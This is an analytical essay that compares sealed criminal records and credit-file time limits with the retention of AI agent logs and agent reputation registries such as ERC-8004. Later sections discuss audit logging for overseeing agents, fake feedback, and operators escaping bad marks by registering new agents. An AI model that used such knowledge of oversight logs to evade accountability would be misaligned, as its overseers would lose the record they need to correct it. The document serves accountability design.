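About one in three American adults has a criminal record, according to *Clean Slate, Dirty Data* (Chien, 2025), including people who were arrested or charged but never convicted. Around 90 per cent of companies and most landlords run criminal background checks on applicants. Every state lets people ask for at least some records to be cleared. Corda and Lageson cite a 2023 count of 43 states that offer some relief after a conviction for a felony, the more serious type of crime.

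Many states that offer expungement only seal the record, and state laws use at least seven words for such remedies, including "annulment", "erasure" and "vacatur", as Chien notes. Police can generally still read a restricted record, as can some occupational licensing bodies. A county may destroy its copy while the state's central archive keeps another. In Proof Over Precedent's *Study Exposes Complex Criminal Record Clearing Process* (2026), a podcast episode from Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab, researcher Renee Danser says she knows of no jurisdiction that really destroys its records.

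There are arguments for keeping a sealed copy. The NIJ, the research arm of the US Justice Department, notes that police say accurate information about past crimes protects the public. Journalists and researchers also need old cases to check how courts and police behave. A criminal record describes what the state did as well as what the accused did, so destroying it removes the evidence of both.

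A person usually has to petition to have a record cleared. Under an automatic law, the state finds eligible records and clears them without a petition. The broadest of these laws are known as "clean slate" laws, and 12 states have passed one since 2018, starting with Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania's law seals charges that ended without a conviction as soon as the case is over, and some minor convictions after ten years. The state has sealed about 40 million records belonging to 1.2 million people.

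### People who asked

Under Michigan's old law, people with only one conviction could clear it after five years. Prescott and Starr (2020), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, found that only 6.5 per cent did so within five years of becoming eligible. Proof Over Precedent's *Studying the Expungement Paradox* (2026) estimates that about 11 per cent of those eligible would ever do so.

Many people didn't know the remedy existed. Those who did faced ten to twelve steps, including fingerprinting at a police station and a $50 fee that took some of them months to save. They also had to get a certified copy of their conviction from the court and then file it with the same court. Judges were rarely the obstacle, since about three-quarters of applications succeeded and most of the others seem to have failed because the applicant wasn't eligible.

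Within a year, the few people who cleared their records were earning more than 22 per cent above their earlier wage trend, mainly because unemployed people found jobs and people with little work found more.

Expungement may not have caused all of the improvement in earnings. Earnings in the sample fell before people cleared their records and rose afterwards. Someone who loses a job might apply for expungement while looking for a new one that they would have found anyway. Prescott and Starr checked for this in two ways. First, they found that the improvement began when people received the expungement, typically about six months after they applied, which suggests that motivation alone didn't produce it. Second, they looked at people who applied in the first three months after becoming eligible, probably because they had become eligible rather than because of a crisis. These people's earnings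 had been flat before they applied, and the total change was similar.

Clearing their records probably helped the people who sought it, but they had only one conviction each and believed in the remedy strongly enough to go through a dozen steps. Starr expected automatic clearing to have a smaller effect.

### People who did not have to ask

Proposition 47, a California ballot measure, reduced certain drug and theft felonies to misdemeanours, and officials in San Joaquin County worked through the old convictions in a nearly random order. *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2023) linked the results to tax records. People who had probably requested the change were more likely to have jobs afterwards. The larger group, whose convictions officials had reduced without being asked, saw no benefit. Some of them may not have known about the change, so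 the researchers notified a subset, but that made no difference either.

A reduced felony still appears on a background check as a less serious offense, so the same economists turned to laws that can clear a whole record. In *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (2024), Agan, Garin and colleagues matched court records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and one Texas county to federal tax data.

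One of these laws is the Fair Credit Reporting Act. For jobs that pay less than $75,000 a year, it bars companies that sell background checks from reporting charges that were filed more than seven years ago and did not lead to a conviction. Federal law sets no time limit on reporting convictions, but Maryland sets a seven-year limit for low-paid jobs. The companies seem to obey. The economists checked over 11 million charges in a large provider's reports and found no charge without a conviction that was more than seven years old.

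If the record itself was keeping people out of work, employment should jump in the eighth year. The economists found no such jump among about 212,000 people who had no convictions and whose last charge had ended without one. For misdemeanour charges, the estimates are precise enough to make a gain of even half a percentage point unlikely. They also found no improvement among roughly 110,000 people with convictions in Maryland, where the limit also applied to convictions, compared with about 430,000 in the other places.

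The economists also used Pennsylvania's automatic sealing to study more recent records. They compared people aged 18 to 25 whose charges the state sealed between June 2019 and June 2020 with others whose charges stayed visible because they owed court fines or fees. Again they found no gain in employment, even when sealing came only 18 months after the charge.

The exception was gig work through online platforms, mostly driving. In the first year after the seven-year limit, the share of people doing such work more than doubled, rising by 0.4 percentage points from a base of 0.3 per cent. A ride-hailing company runs a background check but gives little weight to an applicant's earlier jobs, so clearing the record helps people get this kind of work.

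### The Kansas trial

The study with the strongest design is a randomised trial that the Access to Justice Lab ran with Kansas Legal Services, which gives free legal help to people on low incomes. The researchers couldn't ask judges to clear records at random, so they randomised who got a lawyer. Of 348 people, about 178 got a lawyer for the whole case, and the rest got online self-help forms and the offer of a half-hour consultation. Within two years, 83 per cent of the group given a lawyer had cleared their records, compared with 9 per cent of the other group.

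Comparing the two groups directly would understate the effect of clearing a record, because some people with lawyers failed to clear theirs and some without lawyers succeeded. The usual correction is to divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in clearance rates, which here is 74 percentage points. For example, if the share with full-time jobs were three points higher in the group with lawyers (an invented figure), the estimated effect of clearing a record would be 3 ÷ 0.74, or about four points. This method assumes that lawyers affect their clients' lives only by clearing their records.

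*The Final Stage Reentry Project* (2026), the researchers' report to the NIJ, calls the results "depressing". People with cleared records became more hopeful about jobs and housing, but the researchers detected no other improvement. The figures in the table come from *Expungement Expectations vs. Reality in Employment* (2026) and *Will Clearing a Criminal Record Lead to Happiness (and Housing)?* (2026), two more episodes of the lab's podcast, Proof Over Precedent.

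| Outcome after two years | Effect of clearing a record | Benefit that the data make unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling deterred from applying for jobs | About 5 points lower | |
| Feeling deterred from applying for housing | About 3.5 points lower | |
| Unemployment | None detected | A fall of 4.5 points or more |
| Full-time employment | None detected | A rise of 2.3 points or more |
| New job applications | None detected | A rise of 2.4 points or more |
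| Housing | None detected | More than 1 to 3 points, depending on the measure |
| Wages and income | None detected | Intervals too wide to tell |
| Life satisfaction | None detected | Hard to interpret |
| Reoffending | None detected | Not given |

The trial's wage result doesn't rule out a large rise in pay, so the Michigan finding could still be right. But such a rise would have to come mostly from promotions, because people with cleared records didn't apply for more jobs. Marilyn Harp, the retired director of Kansas Legal Services, gives the example of a nursing assistant who can help patients out of bed but needs a clean record before she may give them medicine. Some people must benefit this way, but probably not many.

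The employment limits in the table are surprisingly tight for a study of 348 people. A simple comparison of two groups within a sample that size would leave a margin of roughly ten points either way. The researchers presumably gained precision by measuring the same people many times and adjusting for their earlier earnings, so the limits depend on a statistical model. The lab's director, Jim Greiner, doubts that even the rise in optimism about jobs would remain statistically significant after a correction for testing so many outcomes.

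Most participants already had jobs and stable housing when they joined. People in worse circumstances might gain more from a cleared record, but they are less likely to seek out a lawyer.

### Harm that later clearing cannot undo

The Michigan results differ from the others partly because of who applied. People who petition may be about to look for work or know of a job that they can't get only because of their record. Automatic clearing also reaches people who have given up looking for work, are happy in their current jobs, or have other problems that keep them out of work. The best evidence for this explanation comes from San Joaquin County, where the same relief was followed by better employment only among people who had probably asked for it.

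To explain why the others gained nothing, Agan and colleagues suggest that the record does its damage early, which they call scarring. A person loses a job or an offer soon after the charge, and then has a gap in her work history or settles for temporary work. When the state seals the record years later, the next employer still sees the gap.

The timing of the job losses fits this explanation. Employment fell in the year of a first charge and was still lower six years later. The drop was between 10 and 20 percentage points after a felony conviction, and about six points after a misdemeanour charge that ended without conviction. The rise in gig work also fits, since a gap in someone's work history matters least there. The economists also cite experiments on medical debt. Paying off the debt more than a year after it arose did not improve people's finances or mental health, but relief just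 before patients left hospital increased their use of health care.

However, addiction, illness or a family crisis could cause both the charge and the lost job, and sealing the record would not fix any of these problems. Employers may also no longer care about an old record by the time it is sealed. Agan and colleagues asked about 1,000 people with hiring experience whether they would hire a well-qualified applicant with one of eight criminal histories. The table shows the share who said they definitely or probably would.

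| Applicant's history | 1 to 3 years ago | 4 to 7 years ago | 8 to 10 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug misdemeanour, convicted | 42% | 75% | 90% |
| Drug felony, convicted | 29% | 63% | 82% |
| Theft felony, convicted | 14% | 51% | 76% |
| Theft felony, charged but not convicted | 42% | 77% | 90% |

These are survey answers, and employers may be less forgiving in practice. But if the answers are roughly right, a seven-year limit mostly hides records that employers would have overlooked and leaves the damaging ones visible. Forgiveness can't be the whole explanation, because then employment should have recovered as records aged. It does fit well with the other explanation, because people lose job opportunities while the record is fresh, and by the time it stops mattering they have a worse work history.

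Both suggest that states should clear records much earlier. In 2021 slides about their research, Prescott and Starr give waiting periods of up to 20 years, and in Kansas most people had to wait three or five years after completing their whole sentence, including any probation. Greiner concedes that it is odd to propose offering a remedy to more people after it failed in a trial. The proposal needs its own test, because sealing records soon after a charge may also do little. Agan and colleagues couldn't study early sealing because the most recent charges in their Pennsylvania data were about 18 months old when the state sealed them.

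### Sealed records that stay visible

The Clean Slate Initiative, which campaigns for laws that clear records automatically and helped pay for the economists' research, replied to the Pennsylvania findings in *New Research on the Labor Market Impacts of Clearing Non-Conviction Records*. It points out that the sealing coincided with the start of the pandemic, when young workers lost jobs at a high rate. The economists' research also covered only people aged 18 to 25 and only charges without convictions, and it didn't measure housing, education or health.

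The first objection is fair because, although the pandemic hit both groups, a cleared record can't help much when few employers are hiring. The other objections are somewhat weaker now. Maryland's limit covered convictions and older people, with the same result, and the Kansas trial looked at housing and life satisfaction after convictions were cleared.

The way states have carried out these laws gives supporters a better argument. Utah paused new automatic clearances in 2024 because of its backlog. Connecticut's law had helped 13,600 people by spring 2024, instead of the 80,000 the state had expected, because of old technology and unsettled legal questions. When records are incomplete or exist only on paper, staff have to do supposedly automatic work by hand. Paper Prisons' *Advancing "Digital Juneteenth" with the Santa Clara County Public Defender* (2026) reports that many people in California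 don't know the state has cleared their records. They may therefore not apply for jobs they could now get.

Companies that sell background checks also build their own databases, and a company that doesn't update its copy may report a record that the state has sealed. This can leave a person worse off than if the record had never been cleared. In Michigan, for example, a person with a cleared record may answer "no" when an application form asks about convictions, and an outdated report would then make it look as if she had lied.

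Chien checked thousands of commercial reports against the law in five states. On average, 2 per cent contained a record that the law restricted, far fewer than in states without such laws. *New Research Shows Automated Sealing for Non-Conviction Records Works*, from the Clean Slate Initiative campaign, presents this as 98 per cent of sealed records staying hidden. But Chien counted reports, not sealed records, and a report on someone who never had a restricted record can't reveal a failure. Her estimate that states cleared about two-thirds or more of the eligible records is more useful. That is far more than petitions achieve, but up to a third of eligible records were still open.

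The Kansas researchers saw how a court order to clear a record can fail. The order had to reach the court's own files, any lower courts, the police, the jail, the probation office and the state's bureau of investigation, which then had to tell the FBI. The state's prison authority at first thought the order didn't apply to it. In a few cases the conviction was removed but the prison stay remained, with no reason given for it. The lab and Kansas Legal Services began searching for cleared records to make sure they were gone.

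Chien proposes that states audit their own clearances and let people see and correct their records for free. She also wants the law, or the contracts under which companies get court data, to require the companies to delete records the state has sealed.

### When a record stops predicting anything

The law's waiting periods are mostly round numbers. Criminologists have a better method for deciding when a record no longer helps predict another arrest. They follow people after an arrest and calculate, for each later year, what share of those not yet rearrested are arrested that year. They then compare this risk with that of other people of the same age. The record stops being informative roughly when the two risks are equal.

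In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) followed about 88,000 people first arrested as adults in New York State in 1980. For those arrested at 18, the risk of arrest fell to that of the general population of the same age after 7.7 years if the first arrest was for robbery, and after 3.8 years if it was for burglary. In Bexar County, Texas, Agan and colleagues found that a recent record, even without a conviction, strongly predicted another offence in the next five years. But by six years after their last charge or conviction, people were no more likely to commit a crime than a random member of the population.

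The risk can fall in this way even if nobody reforms, because people who go years without an arrest were probably low-risk from the start. Suppose that 100 people have a new record, and that 50 of them have a 40 per cent chance of arrest each year and the other 50 have a 5 per cent chance (invented figures). The average risk in the first year is 22.5 per cent. After five years, about four of the high-risk people and 39 of the others will have avoided arrest. The average risk for these 43 is now 8 per cent, although no individual's risk has changed.

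This also explains why Prescott and Starr found less crime among people with cleared records than in Michigan's general population. The people with cleared records had already gone at least five years without another conviction and were organised enough to file a petition, so the difference doesn't show that clearing their records made them less likely to commit crimes.

Before the method can be used to set a waiting period, someone has to decide how close the curves must be. People with an old record may always pose slightly more risk than people who have never been arrested, so whoever decides has to judge whether that difference justifies holding the record against them. The method also covers only one use of a record, which is predicting risk. An employer may learn nothing about an applicant from a conviction 15 years ago, but the record of it may still help a journalist show that a police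 officer lied in court.

### What employers do when they cannot see

Hiding criminal records can harm people who never had one. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal history on the application form, though they can usually ask later. In a field experiment published in 2018, Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. Among employers who had asked the question, white applicants received 7 per cent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the question was removed, and 43 per cent more afterwards. Some employers who could no longer see an applicant's record seem to have guessed from race instead.

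Automatic sealing might have the same effect, and Greiner regards this as a serious argument against it. But ban-the-box laws hide everyone's record at the first stage, including recent convictions, while sealing usually removes only old records or charges that didn't lead to a conviction. An employer who knows that a serious recent conviction would still appear has less reason to guess. There is weak evidence of the opposite effect in Pennsylvania, where early sealing may have helped Black people more than others. Whoever closes a record should still check whether the people who used it have switched to a cruder substitute.

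In the appointment case, the clinic's screen may flag patients who cancel. If the clinic hides the flag because agents sometimes cancel by mistake, its receptionists might distrust every patient who books through an agent, or every patient from a poor neighbourhood. It would be better to correct the brother's entry, so that the receptionists have accurate information and don't need to guess.

### Which lessons carry over to agent logs

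The clearest lesson is that restricting access to a record early can prevent harm that deleting it later can't undo. Suppose every receptionist can see the false flag against the brother for a year before the clinic deletes it. By then he may have lost several early appointments, and his treatment may have suffered. Most of this harm would not occur if only a complaints officer could see the flag until somebody had checked the cause. The support worker who clicked "yes" is in a similar position, because a manager who reads her file in the first month may pass her over for a promotion that the insurer won't offer again.

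None of the researchers tested early closing directly. Their finding that late closing does little doesn't show that early closing does much. Limiting access from the first day is still the better bet, because it costs the insurer little and, unlike early deletion, keeps the evidence.

Automatic rules are also better than requests. If only 6.5 per cent of people with a conviction cleared it, even though a job might depend on it, hardly anyone will ask an insurer to erase a log. The brother doesn't even know there is one. The insurer should therefore seal and erase entries automatically according to their date and type, and record both in machine-readable form when it makes each entry. States are struggling to clear records automatically because they wrote complicated conditions, and old files often lack the facts needed to apply them.

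Automatic erasure needs more caution than automatic sealing because a state can reopen a criminal record it sealed by mistake, while an insurer can't recover an erased log. The insurer should also check afterwards, as the Kansas team did, that the booking service and other partners have closed or deleted their copies.

Companies should also remove or correct the consequences of an agent's mistake before they erase the record of how it happened. If the insurer deleted its log while the clinic's flag remained, the flag would be like the Kansas records that showed a prison stay without a conviction.

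Criminal records differ from agent logs in what they contain, which limits the comparison. A conviction is a court's public judgment about a named person, made after hearing a defence. Even an arrest record means that an officer accused somebody of something. An agent's log is mostly raw material that nobody has judged, and it may show that the agent, the insurer or no one was at fault.

The nearest equivalents to a criminal record are the labels that people and programs attach afterwards, such as the clinic's flag, the error on the support worker's file or a safety classifier's score. The risk-decay method suits these labels. The insurer could compare support workers who have approved a wrong action with those who haven't, and remove the mark once their error rates are about the same. The method wouldn't work for the log itself, because the log's usefulness depends on whether anyone has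 discovered the mistake yet.

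## How long bad marks last in credit files and agent reputation registries

Credit bureaus compile files on borrowers and sell reports from them to lenders, landlords and employers. The law usually sets a date on which an old debt disappears from view, so borrowers rarely have to ask anyone to remove it. Economists have measured what happens when a bad mark disappears, and two of them have worked out how long one should last. Developers are now building similar files on AI agents, in a form that nobody can erase.

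### End dates set by law

Under the U.S. Code, a credit bureau may report a bankruptcy for ten years and most other bad marks for seven. The bureau may keep the record afterwards, so these limits are a form of sealing. They don't apply to reports for loans or life insurance policies of $150,000 or more, or for jobs that pay $75,000 or more. When a lender sends an unpaid account to a debt collector, the seven years start 180 days after the borrower fell behind, so passing the debt to another collector doesn't restart them.

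In other countries, the period for most bad marks ranges from three years in Sweden to six in the UK and Canada and 15 in Brazil, according to *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019).

In Germany, how long a paid debt could stay on a credit file was in dispute until recently. A man who had paid three debts up to 21 months late sued Schufa, a credit bureau that still rated his risk of default as "very critical". An appeal court in Cologne held that Schufa should have deleted the marks once he paid, as the public register of debtors would have done. According to heise online's *Credit data storage*, the Federal Court of Justice overturned that ruling because Schufa's data came from the creditors, not the register. It broadly approved an industry code that lets bureaus keep a settled debt on file for three years, or 18 months if it is the person's only one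 and the bureau hears of the payment within 100 days. People in unusual circumstances can argue for a shorter period.

In OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 05.08.2025* (2025), Munich's higher regional court found that a settled default still significantly raises the risk of another one after three years. Lenders therefore lose useful information when the three years end, and someone has to bear the cost.

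### Who gains and who pays

When people go bankrupt under a plan to repay part of their debts, American credit bureaus choose to remove the bankruptcy from their files after seven years instead of ten. Dobbie and colleagues compared these people with others whose bankruptcies stayed on file. When the bankruptcy was removed, credit scores immediately rose by 9 points, from an average of 594. Over three years, credit card limits rose by $1,328, or nearly half, and card debt rose by $781. The share of people with a mortgage rose by two percentage points within a year.

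As with sealed criminal records, removing the bankruptcy flag did little for employment. Tax data on 3.5 million people rule out a gain of more than 0.4 percentage points. Employers probably learned little from the flag, because people with a recently hidden bankruptcy kept their jobs about as often as others. But people with a recently hidden bankruptcy were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card within three years than people with similar credit scores, so the flag was still useful to lenders.

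The result may not hold everywhere. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* that people in Sweden were more likely to have a job if their defaults disappeared from their credit files sooner. Dobbie and colleagues put that gain at about three percentage points, and suggest that a bad mark looks worse to Swedish employers because far fewer Swedes fall behind on their debts.

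In February 2012 a new law in Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting the existing defaults of anyone who owed less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) in total. This removed defaults from the files of about 2.8 million people, or 21 per cent of adults. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019) used machine learning to predict each borrower's risk of default with and without the deleted records. Borrowers who looked safer without the deleted records then borrowed about 12 per cent more. Those who looked riskier borrowed 6.4 per cent less, and because they were the larger group, total borrowing fell by 3.5 per cent.

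The people who lost out were mostly those with no defaults who otherwise resembled defaulters, often poorer people with small loans, because banks could no longer tell the two groups apart as well. The median interest rate on small loans rose from 26 per cent to almost 35 per cent within a year, while rates on large loans did not change. The benefit was also short-lived, since three years later nearly as many people had a reported default as before the law.

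This is good evidence against wiping every file at once, but weaker evidence against letting each bad mark expire after a set time. The Chilean law deleted defaults from the previous month along with much older ones, and recent defaults are probably more informative. Liberman and colleagues also measured only the credit market, so they would have missed any benefits elsewhere, such as in finding work.

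### How a market can fail by remembering everything

*Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) shows that keeping bad marks for ever and letting each lender decide how much they matter can eventually destroy a market, even if old marks still carry some information.

The model has sellers, buyers and an intermediary that publishes feedback. Each seller is either good or bad at any given time, and buyers can't tell which before they buy. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth, then leave an honest good or bad mark. A seller's quality changes at random, as when a firm gets new staff or new owners. The model also applies to lending, where the borrower sells the lender a promise to repay.

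Suppose, using invented figures, that a job costs the seller $100 and is worth $200 to the buyer if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Each seller gets a chance to sell about once a year. About once every two years, the seller's quality is reset at random, with a 40 per cent chance of being good regardless of what it was before. A job from a random seller is therefore worth $80 on average, which is less than it costs.

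If marks last for ever, trade eventually stops. Every good seller at some point turns bad, sells a bad job and gets a bad mark. As the mark ages, the chance that the seller has become good again rises back towards 40 per cent but never above it. No buyer will offer more than $80, so the seller can't sell and can't earn a new mark. One buyer could take a risk on a seller with an old mark and find out whether it had improved, but would bear the whole cost while later buyers got most of the benefit.

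An end date lets these sellers back in. After three years, the chance that a marked seller's quality has been redrawn at least once is 78 per cent, so the chance that it is now good is 0.78 × 40, or 31 per cent. It rejoins the sellers without a mark, and buyers can't tell it from the rest. If buyers see no good marks, the model implies that the share of good sellers in this group is

(*rμ* + *sz*) / (*r* + *sz*)

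where *r* is the number of redraws a year (0.5), *μ* the chance that a redraw gives a good seller (0.4), *s* the number of chances to sell each year (1), and *z* the chance that a seller is good when its mark expires (0.31). The result is 0.51 / 0.81, or 63 per cent. Buyers will pay 63 per cent of $200, or $126, which covers the cost, so trade continues.

| Bad marks last | Good sellers among the unmarked | Price buyers offer | Sellers able to trade | Yearly gain per seller |
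|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 49% | $98 | None | None |
| One year | 54% | $109 | 69% | $6 |
| Three years | 63% | $126 | 47% | $12 |
| Ten years | 67% | $133 | 23% | $8 |
| For ever | | | Falls towards none | Falls towards zero |

The last column shows the value of all jobs to buyers minus their cost to sellers, averaged over every seller, marked or not. It is highest when marks last just over three years. If marks last a much shorter time, too many bad sellers return before they have improved, and if they last less than about seven months, buyers stop buying. Chile's deletion was like cutting that time to zero for one day, and lenders reacted much as the model predicts.

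Good marks have the opposite effect and should disappear sooner. A seller with a visible good mark keeps selling and earning new ones, which leaves fewer good sellers in the unmarked group. In the example, if bad marks last three years and good ones last more than about eight months, buyers stop buying from anyone without a mark, so sellers whose bad marks have just expired can't start selling again.

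Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo show that the intermediary can get the same result as destroying records by keeping them all and telling buyers only whether it recommends a seller. An agent registry could therefore hide an old mark from customers and still keep it for investigators.

The result depends on several assumptions. If the average job were worth more than $100, buyers would risk hiring sellers with old marks, and the market would survive even if marks never expired. If quality never changed, an old bad mark would be as accurate as a new one. Sellers in the model also can't change their names, and buyers never lie.

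The advice on good and bad marks is less certain than the case for an end date. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo acknowledge that Elul and Gottardi recommend the reverse, forgetting defaults and remembering repayments for ever, based on a model in which a borrower's effort matters more. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's result still holds when sellers choose how hard to work, but only if the effort is not too burdensome.

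### A permanent record of agents

A company dealing with an unfamiliar agent has no equivalent of a credit file to check. One proposal is to give each agent an identifier, like an aircraft's registration number, that anyone can use to look up who runs the agent and what has gone wrong before.

The best-known working version of an agent reputation registry is ERC-8004, which De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed as a standard for Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy and that lets people add entries but not remove old ones. ERC-8004 has three registries. The first gives each agent an identifier and links to a file describing it, the second collects feedback from clients, and the third is for independent checks of an agent's work. The first two went live in January 2026, but nobody seemed to have launched the third by May. The standard was still only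 a proposal in October, according to *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorising agents' payments.

In Ethereum's *ERC-8004* registry, feedback on an agent consists of a number and up to two labels chosen by the reviewer, and may link to a file with details. If the reviewer withdraws the feedback, the registry marks it as withdrawn but never deletes it. Anyone can add a reply. *ERC-8004* presents this permanence as an advantage for auditors. But the file with the details usually sits on an ordinary server, where it can disappear. The score would then outlast its explanation, as Anthropic's safety scores can outlast the conversations behind them.

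*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a study of all the registrations and feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
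| Rated agents with no feedback left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of adding an entry | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders, and most of the reviewers are probably not real customers. More than 98 per cent of the feedback contains neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. A single entry can also ruin an agent's average, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a rival could have cut that average to zero with one score of about minus 155,000.

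The designers expected other companies to build services that decide which reviewers to trust, so that no one would have to rely on a plain average. Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet. For now, the registries keep feedback forever, and anyone can fake it. Permanent records close the market in Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, which also depends on honest reviews that the registries lack.

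An end date would also be hard to enforce on a public blockchain. The American limits work because a few regulated bureaus stop reporting old marks. A rating service could likewise ignore entries older than three years, but anyone could still read them on the blockchain.

### What a bad mark on an agent describes

A bankruptcy still refers to the same person seven years later, even if their habits have changed, but an agent's identifier may refer to something almost entirely different within months. In the registries, the owner can transfer the identifier to someone else or replace the file that describes the agent. The registry clears the payment address after a transfer but keeps the feedback. On the proposal's discussion page, *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that the language model isn't part of the agent's identity, although the agent's behaviour depends heavily on it.

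Suppose the brother in the appointment case leaves a bad mark on the insurer's agent for the cancellation on 26 March. In June the insurer switches to a new model, and in August it rewrites the prompt. Whether the mark is still informative depends on what caused the mistake. If the scaffolding cut his name out of the email, the new model gets the same incomplete text and could repeat the mistake. If the old model misread the email, the mark is out of date for this insurer, but other insurers still use the old model, and their agents have the same fault without a mark to show it.

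Good marks become outdated in the same way. An operator could earn excellent ratings with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one, or sell the identifier to someone who wants its reputation. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo note that people have a reason to ask for their bad records to be erased, but not their good ones. A registry should therefore close both kinds of record automatically when the version changes.

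The stigma often spreads from an agent to its maker. Customers may avoid every product of a company whose agent once made the news, including products built on other models. This can be fair, since a company's products may share training methods and weak oversight. But it also penalises companies that look for incidents. A company that erased its transcripts after thirty days would never have found a break-in like Anthropic's in January, and might look safer. Comparing companies by their known incidents is fairer when it also accounts for how many runs each one kept and checked.

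### Starting again under a new name

The main objection to letting bad marks expire is that an operator can abandon a marked agent and register a new one. Registration is easy, and people created 15,607 agents on Ethereum in just 446 transactions. If an operator can already shed a mark in a minute, an end date may seem to make evasion even easier.

The danger raised in the objection is real. In the example above, if every marked seller could immediately return under a new name, the unmarked group would be no better than average, so buyers would offer $80 and trade would stop. But this would happen whether marks lasted three years or for ever, because no seller would wait for a mark to expire.

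Longer marks also give sellers more reason to escape them by taking a new name. A seller with a three-year mark misses about three sales at a profit of $26 each, or $78. With a ten-year mark, it misses about ten sales at $33 each, or $330. An $80 charge for each new name would remove the benefit of escaping the three-year mark but fall far short for the ten-year mark. The charge would also cost an honest newcomer about three years' profit, so it would be fairer to require a deposit that the registry returns after a few years without a bad mark.

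If there is no charge or deposit, customers can protect themselves by distrusting every new agent. Honest newcomers are then worse off because of the evaders, much as Chileans without defaults were worse off because of those who had them. *AgentValve* describes a more precise defence, in which each participant extends a limited amount of trust to others it knows, and an operator gains no trust from honest participants by creating a hundred extra agents. This makes fake agents less useful, but it doesn't identify the company behind them.

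### Marking the version and the operator

A better approach is to attach a bad mark to a particular version of the agent and to an accountable operator, and to end it when either has demonstrably changed. The version would include the model, the prompt, the scaffolding and the agent's permissions. The operator would be a company with a registration number or a person with a verified identity. An operator could not then escape the mark by registering a new agent that ran the same version.

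Taken literally, the rule is too generous, because an insurer could clear a mark by changing one word of the prompt and calling the result a new version, or by selling the agent to a company it had just created. The insurer should therefore have to show that it changed whatever caused the mistake, by giving the new version the same emails many times and checking that it no longer cancels the brother's appointment. One successful run would prove little, because agents often decide differently on identical inputs. A sale should count only if different people now control the agent, and it should clear only marks for the old operator's conduct, such as ignoring complaints. If the buyer runs the same faulty version, the mark for the fault should stay.

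This rule would give operators a reason to keep good logs. An insurer that had erased the emails and the scaffolding log could not show what went wrong, so it could not clear the mark early and would have to wait for the ordinary end date. The registry would still need ordinary end dates for faults that nobody can explain.

The rule makes it harder for small operators to run agents anonymously, because it relies on verified identities. When someone runs an agent alone, a mark on the operator is also a mark on a person, with all the problems of a credit file. A registry could reduce this problem by checking the person's identity privately and publishing only a code that stays the same across all their agents. It would have to keep the link between the code and the name off the blockchain so that the link could still be erased.

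## A retention and access schedule for agent logs

An insurer can clear its agent's bad mark early only if it still has the log that shows what went wrong. But keeping every log for years risks exposing the private emails of everyone who used the agent. Researchers and engineers have suggested several ways to handle this conflict, but most of their proposals cover what a log should contain and who should read it, not how long to keep it.

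### Published proposals

Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to store complete records of an agent's inputs and outputs for an initial period, and to keep them longer if an incident needs investigation. They suggest a longer initial period where incidents are more likely or could be worse, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions, can buy things from a user's account or reads about weapons. They don't specify a length but recommend practices like Anthropic's, which kept text for 30 days by default and longer if it broke the company's rules.

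An extension helps only if someone asks for it before the log is deleted. In the appointment case, the brother learned of the mistake after a 30-day period would have ended. The longer period for risky settings would have kept the log long enough, but only if the insurer had classed medical bookings as risky.

Other proposals divide the log into parts. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which came out of a three-day workshop of 30 experts in March 2026, recommends layered audit trails, with separate retention rules for routine data and for evidence that regulators may need. It also suggests testing any such design by asking whether developers, courts, regulators and affected users can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. Shi and DiFranzo similarly want organisations to be able to extract "the minimum evidence needed for a dispute"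 from a fuller record. Only 9 of the 63 documents they examined dealt clearly with privacy and surveillance.

Someone has to decide the minimum. Cranefield and Oren point out that the person giving an account and the person demanding it may disagree about what is relevant. If the insurer alone decided, it might leave out what the support worker saw on her screen. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* concludes that logs that several organisations must piece together still need specific access and retention rules.

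Two proposals do name a retention period, but both are Internet-Drafts, which the IETF has not endorsed. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) recommends at least 12 months because that was the most common threshold among the existing rules it compared. Those rules include the EU's six months for high-risk AI, the payment card industry's 12 months (with three months of logs immediately available), and a US federal rule of 12 months plus another 18 in cold storage. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) recommends 12 months for high-risk systems, to leave time for audits and investigations, and six months for all others.

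Neither draft presents evidence of how long after an event people ask for logs. The card industry also wrote its rule mainly for security logs, which contain far less private conversation than an agent's transcript. Birkholz and colleagues apply their 12 months to whole conversations, including reasoning traces where available, so the brother's biopsy email would stay on file as long as the record of the cancellation.

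Sharif avoids this by keeping raw text out of the audit trail, which contains only hashes of the agent's inputs, its outputs and the details it sent to each tool. Any raw text goes into a separate system with its own access controls. This protects privacy well but removes too much information from the trail. A hash of the cancellation request doesn't show which appointment the agent cancelled, so once the raw text was gone, the insurer would struggle to find the entry from the brother's booking reference.

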